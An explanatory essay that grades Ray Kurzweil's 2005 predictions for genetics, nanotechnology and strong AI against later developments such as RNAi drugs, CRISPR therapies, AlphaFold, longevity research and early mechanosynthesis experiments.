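# Kurzweil's timeline of the genetics, nanotechnology and robotics revolutions

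## What Kurzweil predicted in 2005

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast three overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) for the first half of the twenty-first century. Kurzweil built the first reading machine for the blind, later made music synthesizers, and by 2024 was a principal researcher at Google. He has published technology forecasts since the late 1980s. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) devotes the fifth of its nine chapters to the three revolutions and gives dates for them.

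G stands for genetics, by which Kurzweil means biotechnology in general. The aim is to understand the information processes that run living things well enough to reprogram them against disease and ageing. N stands for nanotechnology, specifically molecular nanotechnology (MNT), which builds products by placing molecules or even single atoms where a design calls for them. It has little to do with making very small particles in bulk. R stands for robotics, but he writes that the real issue is strong AI, his term for artificial intelligence that exceeds human intelligence. He argues that a mind that capable will find its own way to get a body. All three lead up to what he calls the Singularity, the merger of human and machine intelligence, which he dates to 2045.

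Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, used the GNR label five years before Kurzweil's chapter. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in the April issue of Wired, contrasted "genetics, nanotechnology, and robotics (GNR)" with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. The Register (2000) was already repeating the abbreviation on 17 March. Joy traced his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of his next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in a hotel bar. Kurzweil tells the same story and says his manuscript had presented the three technologies. So the ideas came from Kurzweil, though he may have taken the abbreviation from Joy. Joy grouped the technologies because they shared a danger, that their products could copy themselves, and Kurzweil later arranged the same three into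 a timetable.

### The law of accelerating returns

The dates come from what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, his claim that information technologies improve exponentially because engineers use each generation, of computers for example, to design the next. He also argues that as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in improving it, so the rate of growth also increases. His example is the computer industry, which consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s and took in more than a trillion dollars a year by 2005.

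In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil estimated that by 2023 one dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had when the first book came out in 2005. That is roughly 13.5 doublings in 18 years, or one about every 16 months.

Growth on that scale is enormous, but it is slower than he had expected. In 2005 he wrote that the price-performance of computing was doubling every year and that the doubling was itself speeding up. Eighteen yearly doublings would have multiplied the computing a dollar buys by about 262,000, roughly 23 times the increase he later reported. Growth remained exponential, but it did not accelerate as he had predicted.

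Kurzweil uses a separate rate for progress in general, estimating that the pace at which people replace one basic technical approach with another doubles every decade. He uses this rate to shorten other people's forecasts. At a debate on molecular manufacturing, a Nobel laureate on the panel said that self-replicating machines of this kind were a hundred years off. Kurzweil answered that this was about right at the current pace, but that with the pace doubling every decade, the same work would take only twenty-five years. His figure is correct if each decade is counted at the pace reached by its end, which gives twenty years' worth of progress in the first decade, forty in the second, and forty more in the next five years. If the pace rises smoothly instead, a century of progress takes about thirty years. That five-year difference is significant for a forecast of "around 2025".

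The timeline also depends on a bigger assumption, that the law of accelerating returns applies to medicine and chemistry. The law covers information technologies, and neither field is obviously one, but Kurzweil argues that both are becoming one. His section on genetics describes the genome as compact software, and his section on nanotechnology describes a world in which almost all of a product's value lies in its design file. He also says that the key features of technology were shrinking by a factor of about four per linear dimension per decade, which would bring most electronic and many mechanical devices below 100 nanometres by the 2020s. But making features smaller is a different achievement from putting each molecule in its place, and the trend does not by itself show when that will be possible.

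### The dated sequence

Kurzweil put biotechnology first, writing that its revolution was in its early stages and would "reach its peak in the second decade of this century". He presented it as the second of three "bridges" to a much longer life, after present medical knowledge and before nanotechnology. He expected the full realization of nanotechnology to lag biotechnology by about a decade. Later in the chapter, he predicted full molecular nanotechnology (MNT) around 2025 and strong AI around 2029. By full MNT he meant assemblers, machines that build objects from molecular parts under software control and "can turn information into physical products".

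Kurzweil expects machines to improve themselves, but he puts the Singularity some sixteen years after strong AI. He explains the gap with a thought experiment. If a hundred reasonably well-educated people from a shopping mall were asked to improve human intelligence, they would not get far, even with the plans in front of them. A machine that has just reached the level of an ordinary educated adult would be in the same position. It would first have to acquire the skills of scientists and engineers, so he allows for a period of consolidation before runaway growth begins.

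Kurzweil bases the 2045 date on a calculation about hardware. He assumes that 10¹⁶ calculations per second are enough to do what one human brain does, and he puts the total for all humanity at about 10²⁶. He estimates that $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶, as much as all of humanity, by the mid-2040s. He expects the world to be spending about $1 trillion a year on computing by then, enough for a billion such purchases. The machine intelligence created in a single year would therefore be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005, a change he considered profound enough to call the Singularity.

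The 2045 date depends on computing improving much faster than the rate Kurzweil has measured so far. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s takes thirty doublings, or one every five or six months. At the sixteen-month pace of 2005 to 2023, thirty doublings would take about forty years. Kurzweil could reply that strong AI will design better computers once it exists, as his theory predicts.

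### Why the revolutions were to overlap

Kurzweil expected the revolutions to overlap, partly because each would finish what the previous one had left undone. Biotechnology can repair the body, but it is limited to biological materials, chiefly proteins folded from chains of amino acids, which he regards as weak and slow. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who said that humans with perfected DNA would still be "second-class robots". Kurzweil predicted that nanobots, robots the size of a blood cell or smaller, would work inside the body to fix whatever biotechnology could not.

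The other part is that each technology brings dangers that the next would counter. The tools that cure disease also let someone engineer a new virus, a danger Kurzweil expected nanobot defences to end in the 2020s. He thought self-replicating nanobots would be a worse threat than any virus, and that strong AI would deal with them. But the sequence has no further technology to protect people from a hostile intelligence greater than their own. Kurzweil raises this problem and promises a strategy, but concedes that nobody in 2005 could devise one that would absolutely ensure that future AI holds human values.

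Timing therefore matters more here than in most technology forecasts. If each revolution guards against the dangers of the one before, a delay leaves people exposed to the earlier danger for longer. For example, if genetic engineering became cheap before nanobots existed, people would face the threat Kurzweil described without the defence he was counting on.

He was less sure about the order of the last two, and called it a chicken-and-egg question, with strong AI as the chicken and nanotechnology as the egg. If strong AI came first, he argued, a machine that matched people in every area would soon surpass them, because machines can copy what they have learned to one another, pool their hardware and remember exactly. It could then solve any design problems that still prevented a working assembler.

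If nanotechnology came before strong AI, it would provide the hardware for strong AI and help researchers design it. Molecular manufacturing would produce computers powerful enough to run a mind like a human one. Nanobots could scan a working brain from the inside, in enough detail for researchers to finish working out its methods and write them as software.

Kurzweil finds both arguments logical and expects progress in each field to help the other. He expects nanotechnology to come first, by only a few years, and the passage gives no further reason for that order. Elsewhere in the book, his AI forecast depends on nanotechnology less than the chicken-and-egg argument suggests. He expected supercomputers to have enough power to emulate human intelligence by about 2010 and personal computers to have it by about 2020, with good software models of intelligence following in the mid-2020s. At least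 the hardware, then, was due before full MNT. Strong AI could therefore arrive on his date before any assembler existed. If it did, the first half of the chicken-and-egg argument would apply, and nanotechnology would have to wait for AI to design it.

### What the 2024 book kept

In the sequel, Kurzweil again expects that by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test, a test of whether a computer can converse like a person, and that the Singularity will come in 2045. "So we have kept on schedule for the Singularity", he writes. A short Hungarian news item from September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, reports that he still holds to both dates.

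This time Kurzweil covers genetics, nanotechnology and robotics in chapters on intelligence, health and peril rather than in a single GNR chapter. In the introduction, he gives later dates for two of the three revolutions without mentioning the earlier ones.

| Milestone | 2005 book | Introduction and first chapter of the 2024 book |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | Peak in the 2010s | Cures and longer healthy lives in "the coming decade" |
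| Nanotechnology | Full MNT around 2025 | "Maturing nanotechnology" in the 2030s |
| AI | Strong AI around 2029 | Turing test passed by 2029 |
| The Singularity | 2045 | 2045 |

Kurzweil now places nanotechnology after human-level AI, reversing his 2005 order. As evidence that he is on schedule, he cites the price of computing, the progress of AI programs, a fall of about 99.997 percent in the cost of reading a human genome, and early links between brains and computers. None of this evidence concerns building things molecule by molecule. His claim to be on schedule also covers only the Singularity, not the steps that were to lead to it.

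Kurzweil has kept the same date for the Singularity but somewhat changed its definition. In 2005, he defined it as the point when the machine intelligence produced in a year would be a billion times greater than all human intelligence. In 2024, he defined it as people extending their own minds "many millions-fold" by connecting them to computers. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the newer one could be met with less powerful hardware.

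### How to grade the predictions

Kurzweil has graded his earlier predictions generously. He told Fortune in 2017 that of 147 predictions he had made in the late 1990s about the year 2009, 86 percent were correct and 78 percent were right to the year. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reproduces his assessment of 108 predictions from his 1999 book, in which he marked 89 "entirely correct" and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. The magazine calls scoring him "a difficult and contentious exercise", and his counting of late predictions as correct helps explain why. When Fortune asked him for a failed prediction, he named self-driving cars by 2009, but added that this was "not completely wrong" because experimental ones existed.

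Both habits fold separate questions into one score. It is fairer to judge separately whether each predicted capability arrived, whether it came by the date, and whether it came by the route Kurzweil described. The route matters because he presents his dates as the output of a theory. If a capability arrives on time by means the theory did not predict, he deserves credit for the forecast but less for the theory.

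Each prediction gets one of four grades. It is met if the thing exists in the form Kurzweil described, and partly met if the thing exists only as an experiment or covers only some of what he promised, as with the cars. It is missed if its date has passed and the thing doesn't exist. Otherwise it is not yet due. A prediction can be met or partly met before its date.

Kurzweil's "around 2025" and "around 2029" need a margin, and one year on either side is reasonable. The first date then covers 2024 to the end of this month, December 2026, and the second covers 2028 to 2030. With a two-year margin, both periods would include 2027, which would start to blur the order Kurzweil insists on, in which nanotechnology comes first.

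"By the 2020s" is harder to interpret, but it is fairer to give Kurzweil until the end of 2029. Read strictly, the phrase means by the start of the decade, which would make every such prediction due in 2020, but he also wrote "in the 2020s" of much the same developments. The later deadline should not apply where he gave a more exact date. He wrote that manufacturing devices based on nanotechnology would make almost any physical product "in the 2020s", and also that full MNT would emerge around 2025. Both predictions describe the same machines, so they should be judged by the 2025 date.

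## Biotechnology, expected to peak in the 2010s

Kurzweil made his broadest claim for biotechnology in one of the invented conversations in the 2005 book. He tells a character called Molly that "within ten to twenty years" biotechnology will provide the means to stop, and in many cases reverse, each disease and aging process. The twenty years ended at the close of 2025. In a set of questions and answers about the book, Kurzweil gave an earlier date, saying that at its peak in the 2010s biotechnology would let people "overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow down the aging process".

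Kurzweil's plan for his own survival depended on biotechnology. In its first stage, which he called a bridge, he would use existing knowledge to stay healthy until biotechnology matured. At fifty-six he was taking 250 supplements a day and having half a dozen intravenous treatments a week. He wrote that he had reversed his type 2 diabetes and no longer had any sign of it, and he offered his story as instructive. In later remarks, which the LifeArchitect website collects under the title *Ray Kurzweil*, he says that he has diabetes and controls it with an external artificial pancreas. One patient's experience is weak evidence either way.

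### Switching genes off and rewriting them

Of the methods Kurzweil named, RNA interference (RNAi) came closest to what he predicted. A cell makes a protein by reading a messenger RNA copy of a gene. A short piece of matching RNA can make the cell destroy that copy before it is read, which silences the gene. In 2018, US regulators approved the first RNAi drug, patisiran, for a rare inherited disease in which a faulty liver protein damages the nerves. In the main trial of 225 patients, nerve damage scores improved by 6 points over eighteen months on the drug and worsened by 28 points on placebo. A later RNAi drug, inclisiran, roughly halves LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, with two injections a year after the starting doses.

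Kurzweil's RNAi prediction therefore counts as met, on time and by the route he described, though RNAi has narrower uses than he expected. Getting the RNA into the right cells is difficult, and the drugs approved by the end of 2025 all act on the liver. Kurzweil had hoped to use RNAi against viral diseases and cancer. He also wanted to silence a gene that makes fat cells store calories, because mice without the gene in their fat tissue ate freely, stayed lean and lived 18 percent longer. Effective obesity drugs did arrive, but they work differently. Semaglutide, for example, imitates a gut hormone and works mainly by reducing appetite.

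Gene therapy adds working genes to a patient's cells, usually inside a disarmed virus. Kurzweil called it the "holy grail of bioengineering" and identified its main obstacle, controlling where the new DNA ends up. European regulators approved their first gene therapy in 2012, and US regulators approved one for an inherited form of blindness in 2017. By then researchers had a better way to control placement with CRISPR, which they had turned into an editing tool in 2012. It uses a piece of RNA to guide a cutting protein to a chosen site in the genome.

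The first CRISPR medicine, Casgevy, won approval in Britain and the United States in late 2023. It treats sickle cell disease, and 29 of the 31 patients whom researchers had followed long enough went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. In February 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene editor they had designed for his mutation, which caused a rare liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. The team took about six months to design, make and test the treatment. Afterwards he could eat more protein and take less medicine, though his doctors did not call it a cure.

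Kurzweil was more interested in adults, and predicted "designer baby boomers" who would change their genes to prevent disease and slow aging. The closest thing so far is an early trial that CRISPR Therapeutics reported in November 2025. Fifteen people received a single infusion that disables a cholesterol-related gene in the liver, and LDL fell by about half in those given the highest dose. Kurzweil's prediction has been partly met, since gene therapy and editing treat a growing list of diseases, but nobody has used them to slow human aging.

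Kurzweil's own example was less successful. United Therapeutics, a company he helped to direct, had reversed pulmonary hypertension in animals by taking cells from the blood, adding a gene and returning them to the body. Researchers in Canada eventually treated seven patients this way and reported in 2015 that the patients tolerated the treatment, but it has not led to an approved therapy.

### Growing replacement cells

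Kurzweil expected people with type 1 diabetes to receive new insulin-producing cells grown from their own skin or adult stem cells. Because the cells would carry the patient's own DNA, the patient would not need anti-rejection drugs. He noted that a full cure would also have to stop the immune attack that causes the disease.

In 2025 Vertex Pharmaceuticals reported that ten of twelve patients given a full dose of insulin-producing cells, grown from a donor's stem cells, no longer needed insulin injections after a year. But the patients had to take the anti-rejection drugs that Kurzweil wanted to avoid. In 2023 a Chinese team came closer to what he described by reprogramming a woman's own cells, and she stopped injecting insulin about 75 days after the transplant. She was already taking immune-suppressing drugs because of an earlier liver transplant, so her case cannot show whether the new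 cells would have survived without them.

The method also differed slightly from the one Kurzweil favoured, which was to turn one adult cell type directly into another. The Chinese team first returned adult cells to an embryo-like state, building on work Shinya Yamanaka published in 2006, and then grew the type they wanted. The prediction is partly met. Kurzweil's larger idea, that doctors would send young heart cells through the bloodstream until an eighty-year-old had the heart of a twenty-five-year-old, has not come true.

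### Two failed heart drugs

Both heart drugs that Kurzweil singled out were based on the theory that more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, would protect the arteries. One of them, torcetrapib, blocks a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL. In his 2006 Scientific American article *Reprogramming Biology*, he wrote that the drug had proved effective at halting atherosclerosis, the build-up of plaque in the arteries, and that Pfizer was spending a record $1 billion on the final trials.

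Pfizer stopped the main trial of torcetrapib, which involved about 15,000 high-risk patients, that December. The drug had raised HDL by 72 percent and lowered LDL by 25 percent, as intended, but 93 patients taking it died, compared with 59 in the other group. It also raised blood pressure, an effect unrelated to its target.

ApoA-I Milano is a synthetic version of a protein in HDL. Kurzweil cited a trial in which 47 people received five weekly infusions, and their plaque shrank by an average of 4.2 percent. Another company later tested a newer preparation in just over 120 patients, most of them on modern cholesterol drugs. Plaque shrank by 0.2 percent on the drug and 0.9 percent on placebo, and the company abandoned the preparation in 2016.

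Heart medicine did advance, through drugs that lower LDL cholesterol. Geneticists noticed that people born with a broken copy of the PCSK9 gene have very low LDL and little heart disease, and companies developed antibodies that block the protein the gene makes. One of these, Repatha, reached the market in 2015. In a trial of more than 27,000 patients, it cut LDL by 59 percent and major cardiovascular events by 15 percent. Kurzweil takes it and reports an LDL of 10. He chose the wrong drugs, but Repatha is a good example of the method he was promoting, which is to find the biological pathway first and then design a drug to fit it.

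### Protein folding, by another route

A protein starts as a chain of amino acids and folds into the shape that determines what it does. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that nobody could yet simulate this folding because a huge number of forces act between the atoms. He expected supercomputers due around the time his book came out to be powerful enough, and he expected researchers to then use them to simulate drugs as well.

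Faster computers did make some simulation possible. By 2011 a purpose-built machine at D. E. Shaw Research could simulate a dozen small proteins as they folded. But the general solution came from AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system, which won an international prediction contest in 2020 by a wide margin. It predicts a protein's final shape directly, without calculating how the atoms move. It learned to do this from the roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had already worked out in laboratories and from patterns in the sequences of related proteins.

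In a Science Friday interview about his 2024 book, Kurzweil cited AlphaFold's 200 million predicted structures as something he had imagined in 2005 that was "now actually coming true". He said that it "got the shape exactly correct", which is too strong, since the predictions vary in accuracy and come with confidence scores. The capability is real, so his prediction deserves a grade of met, although the capability arrived about fifteen years after the computers he was counting on. He was wrong about how it would be achieved, because researchers needed decades of laboratory data and a new way of learning from it, and extrapolating computing power alone would not have predicted either.

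### Reversing aging

For aging, Kurzweil relied on Aubrey de Grey, then at Cambridge University, who divided it into seven kinds of damage and proposed a repair for each. De Grey expected "robustly rejuvenated" mice within ten years, meaning mice that were functionally younger after treatment than before and lived longer. Kurzweil expected human therapies five to ten years later.

De Grey's prediction was missed. By 2015 the best-known result was for rapamycin, a transplant drug. Researchers gave it to mice at 600 days old, well into middle age, and the age reached by the longest-lived tenth rose 14 percent in females and 9 percent in males. The effect is real, but it is closer to slower aging than to rejuvenation. A stronger candidate for rejuvenation appeared in 2024, when a team at the company Rejuvenate Bio used three of Yamanaka's reprogramming genes on very old mice. The treated mice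 were less frail and lived about 18 more weeks, compared with 9 for the untreated ones. This doubled their remaining life but added only about ten weeks.

Human trials are further behind. Kurzweil described a drug, ALT-711, that would dissolve the sugar-related links that stiffen tissue with age. The drug did not improve exercise capacity in a trial of 102 people with heart failure. Another of de Grey's repairs was to kill worn-out cells that no longer divide. Unity Biotechnology tried this in 183 patients with painful knees and reported in 2020 that its drug had done no better than placebo.

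Newer trials have modest aims. In a rapamycin trial reported in 2025, 114 healthy older adults completed nearly a year on low weekly doses or placebo. The drug did not significantly change abdominal fat, the main measure, although women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue. In January 2026 US regulators cleared Life Biosciences to begin the first human trial of partial reprogramming, in people with optic nerve damage. It will test safety and perhaps vision, but not lifespan.

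### Life expectancy since 2005

Life expectancy at birth in the United States rose from about 77.5 years in 2005 to 79.0 in 2024, much less than it would have if biotechnology had overcome most major diseases. Growth had stalled even before the pandemic temporarily lowered life expectancy. Age-adjusted death rates from heart disease and cancer fell by roughly a quarter, but these remain the two leading causes of death.

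*Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (Olshansky et al., 2024) covers the countries with the longest-lived populations, along with Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019, before the pandemic could affect the results. Life expectancy rose by an average of six and a half years over that period, but in most places the gains were slowing. Olshansky and colleagues concluded that, unless medicine can slow aging itself, no more than about 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men are likely to reach 100.

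The way life expectancy rose in the past undermines one of Kurzweil's arguments. In his 2006 article, he observed that it had more than doubled from 37 years in 1800, and he expected the next large increase to come much faster. But much of the earlier gain came from saving infants and children, who had decades left to live. Preventing a death at eighty-five adds far less to the average, because another disease of old age usually follows soon after.

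Kurzweil's overall prediction was missed, although some of the methods he listed have succeeded. He claimed that the means to stop or reverse each disease and aging process would exist by 2025, and they don't. He can fairly answer that past trends tell us little about a treatment for aging that does not exist yet, and Olshansky and colleagues leave room for one. Averages can also hide a group that is doing much better. The richest Americans already live a dozen years longer than the poorest, according to The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025), but even they don't have the means Kurzweil predicted.

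### Why cheap sequencing did not bring equally fast cures

Kurzweil was right about the price of reading DNA, which he wrote in 2006 was halving every year. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing a human genome at more than $10 million in 2005 and about $500 in 2022, which is at least fourteen halvings in seventeen years.

In 2005 Kurzweil also applied the same growth to medicine, calling drugs "essentially an information technology" whose price-performance doubled each year. His example was AIDS drugs, which had gone from tens of thousands of dollars a year to about a hundred in poor countries. But much of that fall came from generic manufacturers and political pressure on prices. Prices for newer treatments have risen instead, and Casgevy went on sale in the United States at $2.2 million per patient.

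Drug research has also become less productive, the opposite of the trend in computing. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, calculated that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. The causes they proposed included tighter regulation and the need for each new drug to improve on a growing stock of good older ones. The decline seems to have levelled off after about 2010, but productivity has not come close to doubling every year since then.

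Sequencing speeds up the search for a drug target, but most of the development time goes into testing. The trade group BIO calculated that successful drugs in the 2010s took an average of ten and a half years to get from the first human trial to approval, and that only about 8 percent of candidates succeeded. At that pace, a drug had to be in trials by about 2015 to reach patients by 2025. Kurzweil complained that approval in the United States was delayed by five to ten years, but he also wrote that regulation had had "no measurable effect" on the trends in his book. That may be true of computing, but a delay of five to ten years is a quarter to half of a twenty-year forecast.

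Covid-19 vaccines show how fast both the information step and the trials can be. Moderna settled on a design two days after Chinese scientists released the genome of the virus in January 2020, and regulators authorized the vaccine eleven months later. Governments paid for factories in advance, and the virus was spreading so quickly that a trial of 30,000 people soon had enough infections to show whether the vaccine worked. Trials of treatments for aging can't be sped up in the same way, because researchers have to wait for people to grow old unless they can agree on a measurement that reliably predicts lifespan.

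Kurzweil proposes testing drugs on simulated patients. In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how* (2024), an excerpt from the second book, he predicts that by the end of the 2020s simulators will produce "some key safety and efficacy data" in hours rather than years. They could cover far more patients than a real trial, including people with several diseases at once. He accepts that a simulation might miss something and pass a dangerous drug, and he expects political resistance, but he thinks the technology will prevail.

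That prediction is not yet due, but AI has already shortened the earlier stages of drug development. Insilico Medicine used it to find a target and design a drug for a fatal lung disease. In 2025 the company reported that patients on the highest dose had gained some lung capacity over twelve weeks, while those on placebo had lost some. It still had to run a trial with 71 patients to get this result, and will need many more to confirm it.

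Torcetrapib is a harder case for Kurzweil, because a simulation built on what experts believed in 2006 would probably have predicted the rise in HDL correctly but also predicted that the drug would save lives. To predict the deaths, it would have needed to include effects that nobody yet understood. Simulators can replace trials only once they can predict such effects, and researchers will need real trials to find out when they can.

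### The moving date of longevity escape velocity

Kurzweil now expresses his forecast as a date for "longevity escape velocity", a phrase The New Yorker credits to de Grey in 2004. He explains in Jefferson Public Radio's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?* (2025) that people currently use up a year of longevity for each year they live. Escape velocity is the point at which medical progress adds more than a year to remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. People could still die in accidents, but death from aging would keep being postponed.

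Kurzweil described the idea before he regularly used the name. In the 2006 Scientific American article, he expected medicine to reach that point within fifteen years, by about 2021, but it did not.

Kurzweil's later dates for longevity escape velocity have shifted between 2029 and around 2032. In talks in early 2024 he gave 2029. That year also appears in the title of Lifeboat Foundation's *Reaching Longevity Escape Velocity by 2029*, an undated post about one of his conference talks, though the post does not quote him giving it. An excerpt from his 2024 book is firmer evidence for the next date, as he writes there that "the most diligent and informed people" will reach it "by around 2030". In remarks on the LifeArchitect page *Ray Kurzweil*, he says "by around 2032", and Business Today (2026) and Ynetnews report the same year.

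Kurzweil's forecast has slipped by about eleven years in the two decades since 2006, and by two or three years since early 2024. The new date, 2032, has not yet arrived. A small revision is reasonable, but Kurzweil has not identified which of his exponential trends slowed. To meet the new date, medicine would have to add more than twelve months a year to American life expectancy, at least for the people who follow his advice. It currently adds about one month a year.

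He has also shifted much of what he once expected from biotechnology to medical nanobots, which nobody has built. In 2005 he expected biotechnology to stop and often reverse aging, and nanotechnology to finish the job. In the 2024 excerpt, the drugs of the 2020s are "not enough to cure aging on their own" and only have to keep people alive until the nanobots, his third bridge, arrive in the 2030s. He expects people to have largely overcome disease and aging by the end of that decade. The fourth bridge, a backup copy of the mind, would follow in the mid-2040s.

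## Molecular nanotechnology, expected around 2025

In 2005 Kurzweil expected a machine that builds things out of molecules by around 2025. The medical nanobots he now relies on for longer life were meant to come from this machine. He expected nanobots in the bloodstream in "about twenty to twenty-five years", so between 2025 and 2030. They would first keep people healthy and later augment their thinking by communicating with neurons. On the book's website, Kurzweil describes nanorobots "deeply integrated in our bodies, our brains, and our environment" in an answer that begins "Within a quarter century", which also points to about 2030. His boldest medical proposal was to use the full-scale nanotechnology of the 2020s to replace the nucleus of human cells with a tiny computer that would hold the genetic code but would not copy viruses or cancer cells.

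### How the assembler was supposed to work

The American engineer Eric Drexler proposed the assembler, a robot that would build copies of itself from molecules, in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and described it more technically in *Nanosystems* (1992). He combined two older ideas. In the early 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann imagined a robot that builds a copy of itself from a "sea of parts", and in 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman argued that nothing in physics forbids arranging matter atom by atom.

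In Kurzweil's account, a central computer stores the plan for a product and broadcasts each instruction to trillions of microscopic robots at once. Each robot stores just enough data to determine which instructions to ignore, much as a cell carries every gene but uses only some. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* compares the broadcast to a cell nucleus sending messenger RNA to millions of ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machines. The book estimates that an assembler with outside instructions and power could be about 67 nanometres across. Broadcasting is also a safety measure, because switching off the signal would stop the robots from copying themselves.

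Each robot has a single arm, which is "a hundred atoms long" according to an earlier description quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. The tip holds a reactive fragment of a molecule. The arm moves the fragment to a chosen spot on the unfinished product, where a chemical reaction bonds it in place. The arm then collects another fragment. The assembly takes place in a near vacuum behind diamond-like walls so that stray molecules don't interfere. A carbon-rich feedstock supplies the building material and the fuel.

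According to *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, a single robot placing a million atoms per second would need more than a billion years to build a gram of product. The robots would therefore start by building more robots. Going from one robot to 10¹⁸, the highest number Kurzweil mentions, would take about sixty doublings. At the same speed, 10¹⁸ robots could place roughly 20 grams of carbon per second.

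Self-copying would also make the products cheap. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* gives the example of a potato, which contains intricate molecular machinery but costs less than a dollar a pound because potatoes make more potatoes. Kurzweil cites Drexler's estimate of 10 to 50 cents per kilogram for anything from clothing to supercomputers, made in a tabletop unit. That figure assumes almost free energy. *The Spiral of Capability*, from the Foresight Institute, a think tank Drexler co-founded, puts raw materials at tens of cents per kilogram but electricity at about a dollar. Kurzweil relies instead on Drexler's claim that the feedstock would release more energy than the process uses.

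### The Drexler–Smalley dispute

The best-known critic of the assembler was Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon and who was enthusiastic about other kinds of nanotechnology. He argued in Scientific American in 2001 that an assembler would need a separate finger to control each of the five to fifteen atoms that move together in a typical reaction, and that there isn't room for that many fingers. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom would stick to the finger holding it and couldn't be released at its destination.

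Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003. *Drexler Smalley Debate* quotes him as saying that assemblers "neither have nor need" such fingers, because they position reactive molecules, which then react chemically, as enzymes and ribosomes do. Smalley then accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, which the Foresight Institute counted as a concession. But he argued that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water can make little beyond the materials of living things. Drexler answered that his machines would work more like a factory than a cell, and cited calculations that well-chosen reactions could run about a million times a second. In his last letter, Smalley said that pushing two molecules together no more guarantees the right reaction than pushing a boy and a girl together makes them fall in love, and accused Drexler of frightening children with stories of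 self-copying robots.

Kurzweil sided with Drexler in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003) and defended him at greater length in the 2005 book. His best evidence was that chemists had been running enzymes without water since 1984. He also argued, less convincingly, that if Smalley were right, life would be impossible, since ribosomes assemble molecules precisely. But ribosomes join amino acids into flexible chains, in water, using large molecules that surround the ones reacting. They prove that precise assembly is possible, but not that a stiff arm in a vacuum can do it.

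Drexler had the stronger case in the debate over whether assemblers were possible. The New Atlantis noted a year later that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him. But a design with no known fatal flaw can still take a century to build. Kurzweil wrote that later simulations and small molecular machines had validated each aspect of Drexler's concept, but he predicted assemblers within twenty years while admitting that nobody had fully specified one.

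### Doubts about the date and the design

The US National Research Council reviewed molecular manufacturing in 2006 at Congress's request. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency that such systems would eventually reach, or which research would lead to them. It did not call the technology impossible, and it recommended funding experiments that could test the theory.

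Kurzweil could reply that trends often continue even when nobody knows how engineers will sustain them, as happened with computer chips. But he had decades of measurements for chips and none for assemblers, because nobody had built even a poor one.

The British physicist Richard Jones, author of *Soft Machines* (2004), objected to Drexler's design, which relied on rigid gears and bearings. He argued that these would work badly at the scale of nanometres, where water is thick, surfaces stick together, and constant collisions with molecules shake everything, an effect called Brownian motion. Living cells use the shaking and stickiness to fold and assemble their parts, and Jones thought engineers should copy that approach instead of shrinking ordinary machines.

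Drexler's supporters answer that stiff parts in a vacuum avoid most of these problems. This may be true inside an assembler, but a medical nanobot has to work in blood. When the chemist George Whitesides raised a similar objection, Kurzweil replied that the proposed nanobots were at least ten thousand times larger than a water molecule and far more stable than bacteria. Stiffness would keep a nanobot's internal parts aligned, but how much the fluid pushes it around depends mainly on its size and shape. Even a diamond robot the size of a bacterium would be knocked off course about as often as a bacterium. The problem can be managed, since bacteria reach food by repeatedly correcting their direction.

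### Building with single atoms in 2026

Scientists could move individual atoms long before Kurzweil's book. In 1989 IBM researchers spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, using a scanning tunnelling microscope, which images a surface by measuring the tiny current between it and a sharp needle. But those atoms were only resting on a metal surface. An assembler has to make and break strong chemical bonds at chosen places, a process Drexler's followers call mechanosynthesis.

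CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has now done this. Its researchers include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, whose proposed arm tips Kurzweil described in 2005. The company reversed the usual microscope arrangement, so that a flat silicon chip moves over a surface dotted with upright molecules. Each molecule has three legs and a reactive tip, and serves as both the needle and the tool. In the first experiments, reported in late 2025, the tools pulled single hydrogen atoms off the chip in 27 of 28 attempts, according to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*. The article comes from a cryonics publication, where the hope is that such tools will one day repair frozen patients.

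*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes the next step, adding material. The team removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip to prepare a site, brought the chip towards a tool carrying a pair of carbon atoms until a bond formed, and then pulled the chip away. The carbon stayed on the chip in 184 of 197 attempts. The team placed nine pairs in the shape of an X and extended other pairs into four-carbon chains, a structure that nobody had reported on silicon before.

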